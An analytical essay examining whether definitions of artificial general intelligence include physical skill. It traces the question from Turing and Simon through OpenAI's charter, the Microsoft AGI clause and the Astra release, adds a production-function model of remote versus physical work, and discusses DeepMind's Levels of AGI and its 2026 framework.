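# Physical skill in definitions of artificial general intelligence, and the assumption that robotics follows from cognition

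## Why a definition of AGI has to say whether physical skill counts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI with roughly the breadth of ability that a person has. Researchers, companies and forecasters agree on little beyond that, and they disagree about, among other things, whether physical skill counts. Some definitions cover only cognitive tasks, such as writing, planning and analysis, which an AI could do through a computer alone. Others add physical tasks, which require moving or handling things in the world, such as assembling a model car or cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen.

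An AI might do any desk job, including accounting and programming, as well as the people who now hold it, yet be unable to load a dishwasher when connected to the best robot on the market. This system is AGI if the definition covers only cognitive tasks, but it is not, and may be far from it, if the definition includes ordinary physical work. Two people who agree on every fact about the system could therefore disagree about whether it is AGI.

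Whether a real system counts as AGI also depends on the definition. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) sorted prominent definitions by what each treats as the unit of achievement, such as task performance, economic substitution or efficiency in learning new skills. He then tested the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under the performance-based definitions. Whether physical tasks count is a separate choice from the ones he used to sort definitions, since "economic substitution" could mean replacing office workers or all workers. That choice has become more pressing now that OpenAI says AGI may have arrived or become imminent with its model Astra, released on September 3, 2026. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*,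 George Musser points out that the field reached AGI years ago by some older definitions, while by others AI systems still lack essential faculties.

### From "any work" to cognitive work

The separation of mind from body is older than the term AGI. In 1950, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator puts typed questions to hidden players and tries to tell which is the machine. He counted it as an advantage that the game draws a "fairly sharp line" between physical and intellectual capacities. He saw little point in giving a thinking machine artificial flesh, and he thought it would be as unfair to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions as to penalise a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The players may boast about their strength,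 but the interrogator "cannot demand practical demonstrations".

Turing kept to this line when he discussed how to build such a machine. He imagined a "child machine" that a teacher would educate. It would have no legs, so it could not be sent out to fill the coal scuttle, but he thought this hardly mattered, because Helen Keller's education had shown that teacher and pupil need only some means of communicating in both directions. He also suggested another approach, which was to give the machine the best sense organs that money could buy and teach it English by pointing at things. He roughly estimated the brain's storage at between 10<sup>10</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup> binary digits, favoring the lower end, and guessed that the higher types of thinking use a very small fraction of it, with most of the rest used for visual impressions. So Turing did not promise that seeing and moving would be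 easy for a machine that could win his game, and if anything his estimate suggests they would be hard.

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, did not separate physical work from mental work when he predicted in 1965 that machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do" within twenty years. "Any work" includes bricklaying as well as bookkeeping. RealClearHistory's *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) quotes the forecast and remarks that he was wrong, though maybe only about the timing. An earlier essay suggests that Simon did not think the physical half was easy. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) discusses this 1960 essay, in which Simon tried to picture the corporation of 1985. He wrote that people had kept their greatest comparative advantage in the flexible use of their brains, of their senses and hands, and of their legs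 "on rough terrain as well as smooth". The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, because comparative advantage concerns what people do best relative to machines, but by 1965 Simon expected machines to be able to do all of this work by 1985.

Marvin Minsky, another pioneer, also mixed mental and physical skills in a 1970 forecast. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* quotes him as expecting machines that would read Shakespeare, play office politics, "grease a car" and "have a fight".

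The phrase "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in a paper about war, Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997). Gubrud meant systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can serve in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a person's intelligence. His examples include running a mine or a factory, piloting an airplane and planning a battle. Although these operations involve physical work, Gubrud wanted to replace the brain. In his view, industry and armies already had plenty of machinery but had always lacked "a general replacement for the human brain". Once they had it, military production and the fighting itself could run without people. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) omit the words "industrial or military" when they quote Gubrud's sentence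 in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, written for Google DeepMind, so the quotation no longer shows the setting he had in mind.

Computer scientists got the term by another route. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful AI with broad abilities and wanted a less controversial title than their working one, "Real AI". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel says that Shane Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" around 2002. Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, date the suggestion to 2001 and add that he did not know of Gubrud's paper. The description of AGI they quote from the book mentions self-understanding, autonomous self-control and the ability to solve varied problems, including new ones, but does not mention bodies. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024) attribute to Legg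 and Goertzel a definition explicitly limited to cognitive tasks, in which AGI is a machine that can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Morris and colleagues, who also include Legg, note that a system could meet this standard without any robot.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that common definitions of AGI lost their connection with the physical world when it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. The difficulty with objects is part of Moravec's paradox, a 1988 observation that tasks people find easy, such as folding laundry or turning a doorknob, tend to be hard for machines, while tasks people find hard, such as complex mathematics, are often easy for them.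 In Science Friday's *‘Artificial General Intelligence’ Is Apparently Coming. What Is It?* (2025), Mitchell said she expected people to try to "redefine" AGI "into existence". She said the companies leave work such as fixing plumbing and reroofing houses out of their definition because ChatGPT is not going to do it.

Mitchell's account fits the change in definitions from Simon and Minsky to Legg, and the suspicion behind it is reasonable, because a field will reach a goal sooner if it drops the hardest part. But the account is one expert's reading of the history, not a count of definitions, and it cannot be the whole explanation. Turing separated physical from intellectual abilities in 1950, before robotics had had much chance to fall short of expectations. Some later authors also chose to require physical skill. The coffee test, often credited to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and dated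 to 2010 by Morris and colleagues, requires a machine to walk into a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee.

### The assumption that robots follow

Much of the disagreement depends on the robotics-follows assumption, which is the claim that once AI is cognitively general, robots with human-level physical skill will come soon after, without a separate breakthrough. Physical skill here means the ability to control a body or a robot well enough to do physical tasks, not the quality of the robot's motors and hands. People who hold the assumption can mean quite different things by it.

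People who assume that robotics follows from cognition may mean that the general system can already control a robot directly. Engineers would only need to give it the camera images and a way to send movement commands, and it would load the dishwasher. This is the boldest version of the claim and the easiest to check, since anyone with the system and a decent robot can try it in an afternoon.

They may instead mean fast learning. The system breaks some plates at first but improves after a little practice or a few demonstrations, because being able to learn unfamiliar skills is part of what made it general. A failed first attempt would then prove very little. The relevant measures would be how quickly performance improves afterwards and how much practice on real hardware the improvement requires.

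Or they may mean that the general system would do the robotics research. It might never move a robot itself, but would work as an engineer, designing better hands, building simulators and training separate networks to control movement. A breakthrough may well be necessary, but the AI would make it, so nobody would have to wait for human roboticists. Gubrud similarly thought that human-equivalent AI could enormously speed up the development of nanosystems, machines built to molecular precision. This version allows the loosest meaning of "soon", because experiments with real objects and building factories both take time. Someone who holds it could accept a delay of several years without changing their view.

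The research version can be true even if the direct-control and fast-learning versions are both false, just as a clumsy engineer can design an excellent machine tool. It also addresses hardware limits, which the other two do not. If the best robot hands on the market cannot feel a plate slipping, even a system that controls them perfectly will drop plates until someone invents better hands.

None of these claims is part of a definition of AGI. Leaving physical skill out is not a forecast about robots, as Turing's case shows. An author who includes it can still expect robots soon, as Simon did in 1965 when he predicted that machines would be able to do all human work within twenty years.

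Requiring physical skill can delay the year in which AI meets a definition of AGI. Let *C* be the year in which AI first matches people across cognitive tasks, and *P* the year in which it first matches them across physical tasks. AI meets a cognitive-only definition in year *C* and a definition that requires both in the later of the two years, max(*C*, *P*). The gap between these dates is *P* − *C*, or zero if AI matches people on physical tasks first. If robotics follows from cognition, as is often assumed, the gap is small, and a forecast for one definition is nearly a forecast for the other. If that assumption is wrong, the gap could be ten years or forty, and two forecasts of "AGI" may be almost unrelated.

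If a definition of AGI doesn't mention physical work, each reader has to guess what it implies about robots. A reader can easily confuse a definition that covers only cognitive work with one that also covers physical work, without noticing. Suppose a company shows that its system does desk work at a human level and announces AGI. Readers then expect the consequences they associate with AGI, such as factories without workers. Those consequences require physical skill, so readers are assuming that robotics follows from cognition, even if nobody has said so. The same confusion can arise in laws and contracts. Aguilera Briones argues that nobody can settle arrival claims, regulatory triggers or contractual entitlements that depend on AGI until someone has fixed what the category covers.

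### Reasons for leaving the body out or putting it in

Some authors want to measure the mind alone, as Turing did. Their position doesn't depend on any view about robots. A person who loses the use of both arms has not become less intelligent, and a machine that never had arms should not be considered less intelligent for lacking them. But it is hard to say where the mind stops. Catching a falling plate takes perception, prediction and timing as well as muscle. Burnell and colleagues, whose framework is expressly about cognition, list motor movements among the things a mind produces, alongside speech and text.

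Other authors may leave out physical skill because they expect capable robots to follow soon after cognitive AGI. Physical tests are slow and expensive, and if that expectation is right, including them would barely change the date at which AGI is reached. This reason for a cognitive-only definition depends on the expectation being right, but wanting to measure cognition alone would still be a reason even if robots took another fifty years.

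The argument for including physical tasks in a definition of AGI often starts from the word "general". People cook, carry, repair and build as well as reason, and a system that can do none of these physical tasks lacks a large part of the human range. Mitchell, however, told Science Friday that humans do not really have general intelligence, only specific kinds suited to the environments they live in. Her view weakens "general" as a description of people, but it does not obviously favour leaving physical tasks out, since handling objects is as much a part of those environments as working at a keyboard.

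Other authors care less about intelligence than about what happens once the machines exist. Gubrud, the clearest example, was worried about arms races, which need mines, factories and aircraft, so a definition that covered only desk work would have missed what frightened him. How much physical skill such a definition should require depends on the effect the author has in mind. Mass office layoffs would require none, while automated house-building would require a great deal. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by "economically valuable work", but that phrase alone does not make clear whether physical work counts.

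## OpenAI's "economically valuable work" and how it came to mean digital work

The charter that OpenAI published in 2018 gives the name AGI to "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This wording does not exclude physical work. Laying bricks, bathing patients and driving trucks are economically valuable, since people are paid to do them, and a "system" can be a robot as easily as a chatbot. The definition also does not name any mental ability, so a machine that picked strawberries faster and better than human pickers would count towards meeting it even if the machine could not hold a conversation.

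The definition's phrase "highly autonomous" also rules out a system that needs a person to direct each step. "Outperform" sets a higher bar than Legg's definition, under which a machine only has to match people. "Most" is looser, since it leaves nearly half of all work to people, but OpenAI did not say whether it was counting jobs, tasks, hours or wages. In *Do we already have AGI?*, the writer Benjamin Todd takes the definition to mean that you would rather hire an AI than a human for almost any job, which is stricter than the charter's requirement of a majority. Todd, writing before Astra came out, thought AI had clearly not reached this point.

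OpenAI was working on robots when it wrote the charter. According to VentureBeat, it released Roboschool, free software for controlling simulated robots, in May 2017. The same year it announced a physical robot, trained entirely in simulation, that could learn a new task after seeing it once. In 2018 it released more simulated environments for robotics, along with an implementation of Hindsight Experience Replay, an algorithm that learns from failed attempts. A reader in 2018 could fairly have assumed that OpenAI's definition included physical work, though these projects don't prove that OpenAI meant it to.

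OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a different definition, describing AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". People wouldn't call a robot smart for picking strawberries, and a system could be smarter than every human without being able to pick fruit. Physical work therefore counts under the charter's definition but apparently not under this one.

In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation and governance at the University of Sydney, criticizes both definitions. She asks which humans OpenAI has in mind when it says "smarter", and smarter at what. Against the charter's definition, she argues that economic value depends on wages, regulation, institutions and what a society chooses to reward. This affects how much physical work counts, because if care workers earn little, their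 work makes up only a small part of a total weighted by pay, however hard it is to automate.

### OpenAI closed its robotics team twice

In a footnote to their survey of AGI definitions, Morris and colleagues grant that the charter's phrase "economically valuable work" might imply robotics. But OpenAI shut down its robotics research division in 2021, which they take as a sign that the company did not intend that reading.

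The reasons OpenAI's leaders gave for the closure support a weaker conclusion. VentureBeat's 2021 report, on which the footnote relies, quotes the OpenAI cofounder Wojciech Zaremba as saying that he still believed in the robotics team's approach and thought the work would have continued "if we were a robotics company", but that for building AGI "there were some components missing". Shao (2026), in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, dates the closure to 2020 and adds that Zaremba later cited the shortage of robot data and a more efficient path to AGI through other methods. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has described the closure as a matter of priorities. 茄子 (2026), in *奥尔特曼最新访谈*, a Chinese summary of an interview with him, lists robotics as the project OpenAI gave up when it started on the language model GPT-3, much as it later gave up its video generator Sora to concentrate on coding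 agents.

So OpenAI did not think it had to work on robots to build AGI. That leaves open whether the finished AGI would have to do physical work, because a company that expected a sufficiently intelligent system to master robots later would also have closed the team. The footnote has some basis, though, because Zaremba's contrast between OpenAI and a robotics company suggests that physical skill was not central to what he was trying to build.

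Shao reports that OpenAI then returned to robotics, rebuilding a team in 2024 and announcing a partnership with the startup Figure to develop AI for humanoid robots. The partnership ended in February 2025, when Figure decided to develop its own AI. OpenAI opened a robotics laboratory the same month, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI Builds Humanoid Robotics Lab, Expands More Than Fourfold Since Launch* (2026). By January 2026, about 100 people there were collecting data and training a robotic arm to do basic household tasks. TMTPost's sources called the effort exploratory and not central to the company's mission.

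In its job postings, however, OpenAI used the term AGI for something that acts in the physical world. The Decoder, summarizing a report by Wired, writes that the postings presented "general-purpose robots" as a way to make progress toward AGI. One of them, *Operations Program Manager*, gives the team's aim as "advancing toward AGI-level intelligence in dynamic, real-world environments". But job postings are weak evidence of how OpenAI defines AGI, since anyone recruiting for the company has good reason to mention AGI.

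In June 2026 Altman announced OpenAI Robotics, which had grown out of the company's research on simulating the world. 秦 (2026), in *OpenAI官宣进军机器人赛道，短期内专注研发协助型机器人*, reports that Altman wanted the robots to help skilled workers build infrastructure in the short term, and imagined that in the long term everyone would have a personal robot to do whatever they needed.

Five months later OpenAI disbanded the stand-alone team. It moved the robotics researchers into its main research group and the hardware and applied staff into its Applied organization. A spokesperson told Shao that the company was not retreating from robotics. At the start of the year, OpenAI's researchers had assumed that the best approach was to build on models such as Sora, which needed some implicit understanding of the physical world to generate realistic video. They then found they could apply the company's general-purpose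 models, including Astra, to robots directly. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Shao that OpenAI seemed to regard robotics as "no longer a special problem", but as one more application of general intelligence, like tools for coding or legal work.

This is the boldest version of the assumption that robotics follows from cognition, in which the general system itself controls the robot, and OpenAI has now reorganized its staff around it. OpenAI's explanation for the second closure was almost the opposite of the one DeepMind's reasoning would suggest, which is that the company had again lost interest in physical work. There may also have been a financial motive. Shao notes that OpenAI is under pressure to cut costs, with a reported operating loss of $10.9 billion in its most recent quarter, and merging teams is an easy way to look focused. OpenAI still plans to build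 a humanoid robot, and Altman is aiming for a first public demonstration in 2027.

OpenAI does have some evidence for its view. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes Astra controlling robot arms by specifying the exact positions of the gripper, whereas earlier language models mostly gave high-level instructions to a separate robotics model. This is impressive for a model that OpenAI released mainly for computer work. However, Astra is nowhere near outperforming people at physical work, and it has to pause for seconds at a time to compute its next movement, which is far too slow for most robotics tasks.

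Altman's forecasts suggest that he leaves physical work out when he talks about AGI. *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, 龙's Chinese summary of an interview from the summer of 2026, reports that he said AGI was very close and that GPT-5.6, a model that preceded Astra, was already near the threshold. He expected robots to have their "ChatGPT moment", when the technology reaches the general public, in two to three years. If AGI had to outperform people at physical work, it would be odd to call it very close while expecting robots to become popular only years later. Robots that outperform people would probably take longer still, because ChatGPT became popular long before language models could do most office work.

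Parvez (2026) reports in *OpenAI is building a humanoid robot* that Altman also thinks a robot's "brain" is harder to create than its body. If he's right, a company that makes better general-purpose models is working on the main bottleneck in robotics, and it makes sense to put the roboticists in the same group as everyone else. If the main bottleneck is the hands, better models will help much less.

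### How much work is "most"?

Whether the charter covers physical work matters a great deal because jobs that people could do remotely probably account for a little less than half of US wages. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that people could do about 37% of US jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs account for about 46% of all wages.

If physical work counts, an AI that outperformed people at all of these jobs would still not be AGI under the charter. It would fall 4 percentage points short of half of all work measured by wages, and 13 points short measured by number of jobs. Reaching half by wages would mean taking over about 7% of the remaining work, and automating one or two large physical occupations might be enough. Reaching half by number of jobs would mean taking over about a fifth of the remaining jobs, which would require much more capable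 robots.

If physical work doesn't count, the same AI does 100% of the relevant work. In fact it could be far less capable and still qualify, since it would only need to outperform people at most remote work. That is a little over 23% of all wages, or about 19% of all jobs. **Adding the word "cognitive" to the charter's definition would therefore lower the threshold from half of all pay to less than a quarter.**

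These calculations treat each job as either remote or physical, which is too simple. A nurse writes up notes and a builder prepares estimates, so an AI without a body could do parts of many jobs that nobody can do from home. If OpenAI meant most *tasks*, an AI that works only through a computer might be able to do more than half of them. But even if an employee can do a job from home, software may not be able to do it better. Some of these jobs depend on clients trusting a particular person, or on someone being legally responsible for the result.

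OpenAI had to decide how to interpret "economically valuable work" when it designed GDPval, a 2025 benchmark that measures how well models do such work. It started with the sectors that contribute most to US GDP. From those sectors, it selected occupations that pay well or employ many people and whose work is mostly digital, using O\*NET, the US government's database of the tasks each occupation involves. Professionals compare a model's output, such as a report or a spreadsheet, with what a human expert produced for the same assignment.

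GDPval's selection excludes physical work, which is sensible for testing a language model. But even if a model won every comparison, the results would not show whether it could lay bricks, lift a patient, or do the parts of the selected jobs that require being there in person. A perfect score would therefore establish that a model meets the charter's definition only if we first decide that physical work doesn't count.

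### The AGI clause in the Microsoft contract

For several years, a lot of money depended on what AGI meant. In 2019 OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when that had happened. Microsoft was reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely (Fortune, 2025).

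The charter's definition is too vague for a contract like this, and the two companies reportedly added a more concrete requirement. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported on a 2023 agreement that made AGI depend on profit. According to Willison, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The Decoder describes this requirement as an addition to a definition much like the charter's, in which AI has to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work.

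Profit is a poor measure of what a system can do. A company could earn $100 billion from one popular product that is useless outside its niche, and a software business could pass the test without its system doing any physical work. A system that could do every human job, including the physical ones, might never earn that much if competitors had similar systems and drove prices down. It is also unclear how anyone would have shown that a system could generate such profits before it did. The Decoder noted at the time that OpenAI didn't expect to make an annual profit until 2029.

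In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. It would also keep access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, including any models that count as AGI, so declaring AGI would benefit OpenAI much less than before. The public statements that Willison collects don't include the panel's criteria, so we can't tell whether its members would have asked about robots.

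Fortune's report on the deal shows how easily a paraphrase can drop physical work from the definition. It says OpenAI publicly defines AGI as a system that can perform "most economically-valuable cognitive tasks" at least as well as a human. But the charter does not contain the word "cognitive", and it requires AI to *outperform* people. I doubt Fortune intended to change the meaning.

A reader who knew only the paraphrase would still think the lower threshold applied, which is under a quarter of all pay by the estimates above.

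The clause did not last much longer. OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27 that it will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean the AGI clause is dead, and The Decoder also reports that it is gone. Around the same time, Altman published a new statement of the company's principles. Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes the statement as more concerned with the present, and less with future AGI, than the 2018 charter.

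### Astra and the "AGI era"

By the time OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, its payments to Microsoft no longer depended on whether the model was AGI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended a press briefing about the model with "Welcome to the AGI era". He said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

All the examples in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) are tasks done in software. Astra formatted a legal contract, booked a tennis court and filled out a draft tax return. It also laid out a printed circuit board and created an animated car transmission, but someone would still have to manufacture the board or assemble the transmission. According to Information Age, Brockman particularly emphasized Astra's ability to control a user's computer to fill out forms and work through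 spreadsheets, often at superhuman speed.

Brockman explained further in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said that people have their own definitions of AGI and that the term is "almost this blurry thing". He thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". That threshold depends on what people are willing to call AGI, and it is much easier to meet than the charter's definition. Brockman also recalled an early vision at OpenAI of an AI that would see the pixels on a screen and use a keyboard and mouse, and so could address "any sort of task". This covers only tasks that people do at a computer, and robots do not come up in the interview.

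Brockman had made the restriction more explicit in earlier remarks. In April he said in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the debate about how far text models could go was over, because "it is going to go to AGI". In a transcript on Versolexis, he talks about AI that can handle "any intellectual task of how you use your computer". If this is what he means by AGI, his claim about Astra is at least coherent, but his definition is much narrower than the one his company published.

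Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, went further than Brockman and wrote on X on September 6 that "AGI has arrived". The Free Press Journal reports that he cited the rapid progress of OpenAI's models over four years and credited Nvidia's hardware, on which OpenAI had trained Astra. He had already made a similar announcement that year, pointing to the popularity of software agents such as OpenClaw, according to TechSpot (2026), which suspects he was mostly trying to sell more chips. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports that the stock market reacted little.

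Neither man addressed physical work in these announcements, and AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. Some of their critics left physical work out too. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched "all human cognitive capabilities", and that he expected it to fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. He may well be right, but his objection accepts that cognitive ability is what matters. A critic who held OpenAI to its charter could instead have asked whether Astra can do physical work such as plumbing.

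Information Age reports that Altman has called AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term". This is a strange complaint from the head of a company whose stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, though it's fair to call the term poorly defined.

### What if AI automates only remote work?

Even if AGI only has to do remote work, it could have enormous economic effects. Todd lists AI that can do most economically important remote work as a milestone, partly because it could bring in huge revenues to fund further AI research. He thinks people would become economically obsolete at another milestone, when AI does most economically important tasks more efficiently than humans, "including robotic manipulation".

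A simple model shows how much could depend on the difference. Economists often represent an economy with a production function, a formula that gives the amount of output for any combination of inputs. Here the inputs are remote work, *R*, and physical work, *P*:

*Y* = [*aR*<sup>*r*</sup> + (1 − *a*)*P*<sup>*r*</sup>]<sup>1/*r*</sup>

*Y* is total output, and *a* is remote work's share of pay at the start, which is 0.46 on the estimate above. The exponent *r* equals (*s* − 1)/*s*, where *s*, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily the economy can replace one kind of work with the other. House building has a low elasticity, because extra architects can't make up for missing bricklayers. Sending messages has a high one, because email can replace letters and the people who deliver them. If *R* and *P* both start at 1, output also starts at 1.

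Suppose AI makes remote work unlimited while physical work stays at 1. If *s* is below 1, then *r* is negative and *R*<sup>*r*</sup> shrinks towards zero as *R* grows, so output can never rise above 0.54<sup>1/*r*</sup>. With *s* = 0.5, *r* is −1 and the ceiling is 1/0.54, or about 1.85 times today's output. With *s* = 0.8, *r* is −0.25 and the ceiling is about 11.8 times today's output. At *s* = 1 the formula becomes *Y* = *R*<sup>0.46</sup>*P*<sup>0.54</sup>, and output has no ceiling at this or any higher value of *s*.

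| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the remote work | With 100 times | With unlimited remote work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.71 | 1.84 | 1.85 |
| 0.8 | 2.46 | 4.53 | 11.8 |
| 1 | 2.88 | 8.32 | no ceiling |

The ceilings differ by a factor of more than six between *s* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.8, so a forecast of the effects of remote-only AI depends largely on a guess about *s*. Past data may not help much, since no economy has ever had nearly unlimited remote work. The ceilings can also mislead, because with *s* = 0.8, remote work would have to increase about 400-fold for output to reach half of its maximum.

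In practice, physical work would not stay fixed, because people who lost their office jobs could look for physical ones. If all of the 37% of workers in remote jobs switched and were as productive as the people already doing physical work, physical work would increase by about 59%, and the ceiling at *s* = 0.5 would rise from 1.85 to about 2.9. This is optimistic, because an accountant would need training, tools and machinery to become a good electrician. Capable robots could raise physical work, *P*, much further, and in this model doubling *P* doubles the ceiling.

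The model also creates a problem for the charter's definition, because the price of remote work falls as it becomes abundant. If each kind of work earns what an extra unit of it adds to output, then with *s* = 0.5, a tenfold increase in remote work would reduce its share of total pay from 46% to about 8%. An AI that had taken over every remote job would then be doing a smaller share of economically valuable work, at the new prices, than the people it replaced had done at the old ones. With *s* = 2, remote work's share would rise to about 73%. So whether such an AI outperforms people at "most economically valuable work" could depend on whether one uses the prices from before or after its arrival, and OpenAI has never said which it means.

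Finally, the supply of remote work can't grow without limit while physical work stands still, because AI runs in data centers that people have to build and power. Altman seems to have this in mind. He has said that OpenAI will direct its robotics program at data centers (Constantin 2026, *Sam Altman*), and he has talked about data centers that replicate themselves. If robots can do this construction work, remote and physical work would grow together. Otherwise, the number of available electricians and construction workers will limit how quickly even purely digital AI can expand.

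## Two definitions by mental ability, from Google DeepMind and the Center for AI Safety

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by the work it can do, so whether robots matter depends on which work counts. Researchers at Google DeepMind and at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, have tried to define it by human mental abilities. The brain controls the hands as well as solving equations, so the researchers had to decide whether to include physical skill. DeepMind left physical tasks out of its 2023 definition, but in 2026 it listed control of a robot among mental abilities. The Center for AI Safety leaves out motor skill but tests how quickly an AI can move a mouse pointer.

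### DeepMind's grid of levels

*Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023, revised September 2025) grades AI systems on performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks on which it does that well. An "Emerging" system is at least as good as an unskilled person. A "Competent" one matches the median skilled adult, and an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile. Above these are "Exceptional" and "Superhuman" systems. The comparison group includes only adults with the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is judged against that of people who are literate and fluent in English.

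The grid has one column for narrow systems and another for general ones. A general system must reach a level on most tasks to be rated at that level. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its competitors as "Emerging AGI", because these models could write short essays and simple code competently but were weak at mathematics and getting facts right. Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI" is the level that best fits many earlier definitions, including Legg's.

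The general column is headed "wide range of non-physical tasks", so physical skill cannot move a general system up the grid. The narrow column has no such restriction, so a robot that loaded dishwashers as well as a skilled kitchen porter could enter it as a "Competent" system. But if Astra learned to load dishwashers, its level would stay the same. This fits awkwardly with Morris and colleagues' statement that the ability to do physical tasks "increases a system's generality", since generality is what the columns should measure.

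"Levels of AGI" matches the AGI definition in OpenAI's charter, which it describes as a labor-replacement threshold, to its own level "Exceptional AGI". None of the paper's levels of general AI requires physical work, so the two match only if the charter's definition doesn't require it either.

### Why physical tasks are not a prerequisite

Morris and colleagues propose six principles for a good definition of artificial general intelligence, the third of which restricts the definition to cognitive and metacognitive tasks. Metacognitive abilities include learning a new task and knowing when to ask a person for help. Morris and colleagues consider these abilities essential to generality, and say that physical ability adds to generality but isn't required.

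"Levels of AGI" doesn't require physical skill, partly because most existing definitions already focus on cognitive tasks. That is a sensible reason for people who want to give a field a common vocabulary, but it doesn't show that the existing definitions are right. The paper also notes that physical capabilities seem to lag behind the others, despite recent advances in robotics. The lag alone can't justify excluding them, because the paper also rated mathematics behind essay writing in 2023 and still included mathematics.

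The lag is a practical reason to record physical and cognitive skill separately. If a general system also had to be physically competent, a model might go from writing short essays to proving theorems and stay at the "Emerging" level, so the grid would not show most of its progress. But adding a third scale would solve this problem while still recording physical skill.

Morris and colleagues grant that embodiment may be necessary for some cognitive tasks. A system that has never lifted or dropped anything might not acquire the knowledge of the world that those tasks require. A body could therefore be critical to some routes to AGI, but they don't make it part of the definition. This is consistent with their first principle, which is to define AGI by what a system can do rather than how it does it. Similarly, a chemistry student may need months in a laboratory to understand the subject, but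 a written exam can still test that understanding.

If cognition does depend on a body, developers would need robots to build cognitive AGI, which reverses the assumption that robotics follows from cognition. The gap between cognitive AGI and physically skilled AI would shrink, but mostly because cognitive AGI would come later. It might not shrink by much, since a system could learn about weight and balance from a quite crude robot. A robot that pushes blocks around a table, for example, may teach a system a lot about the physical world but still be far from able to cook dinner.

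Some of the other principles are harder to reconcile with the exclusion. Morris and colleagues want benchmarks to consist of real tasks that people value, even when those tasks are hard to score, and people value cooked meals and care for their elderly parents. They also want a definition to depend on what a system could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it. One robot in a laboratory would then be enough to demonstrate a skill, which answers the objection that physical tests would measure how many robots the world has built.

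### Motor control in DeepMind's 2026 framework

Legg and Morris also worked on DeepMind's next attempt, published in March 2026, in which Burnell and colleagues divide the mind into ten faculties. Eight are basic building blocks, including perception, memory and reasoning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the others. The most important faculty for robots is generation, the ability to produce outputs. The actions it covers are motor control, computer control and tool use. Motor control is defined as the ability to control "a body or robotic actuators" (parts, such as motors, that produce movement). Moving a robot's hand and moving a mouse therefore belong to the same faculty, whereas the 2023 grid counted only moving the mouse.

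Generation covers carrying out an action, but not deciding which action to take. Someone pouring tea has to decide to tilt the pot and then tilt it at the right speed. Burnell and colleagues would assess the decision under reasoning or planning and the tilting under generation, and they think these abilities are at least partly separable. This distinction helps in testing the assumption that robotics follows from cognition. A model that gives a robot sensible instructions has shown that it can decide what to do, but not that it can control the robot's movements well enough to do it.

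Much of what skilled hands need appears elsewhere in the framework. Perception includes judging depth and detecting motion, memory includes an intuitive knowledge of physics, and learning includes picking up skills through practice or by watching someone else. Touch, however, is almost absent. Burnell and colleagues write that touch, smell and a sense of temperature could be highly useful to a system that helps with cooking or manufacturing, but they leave these senses undeveloped because their importance for intelligent behavior is unclear. This is a serious gap for motor control, because hands depend so much on touch that even buttoning a coat is hard with numb fingers.

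### Could a system without motor control pass?

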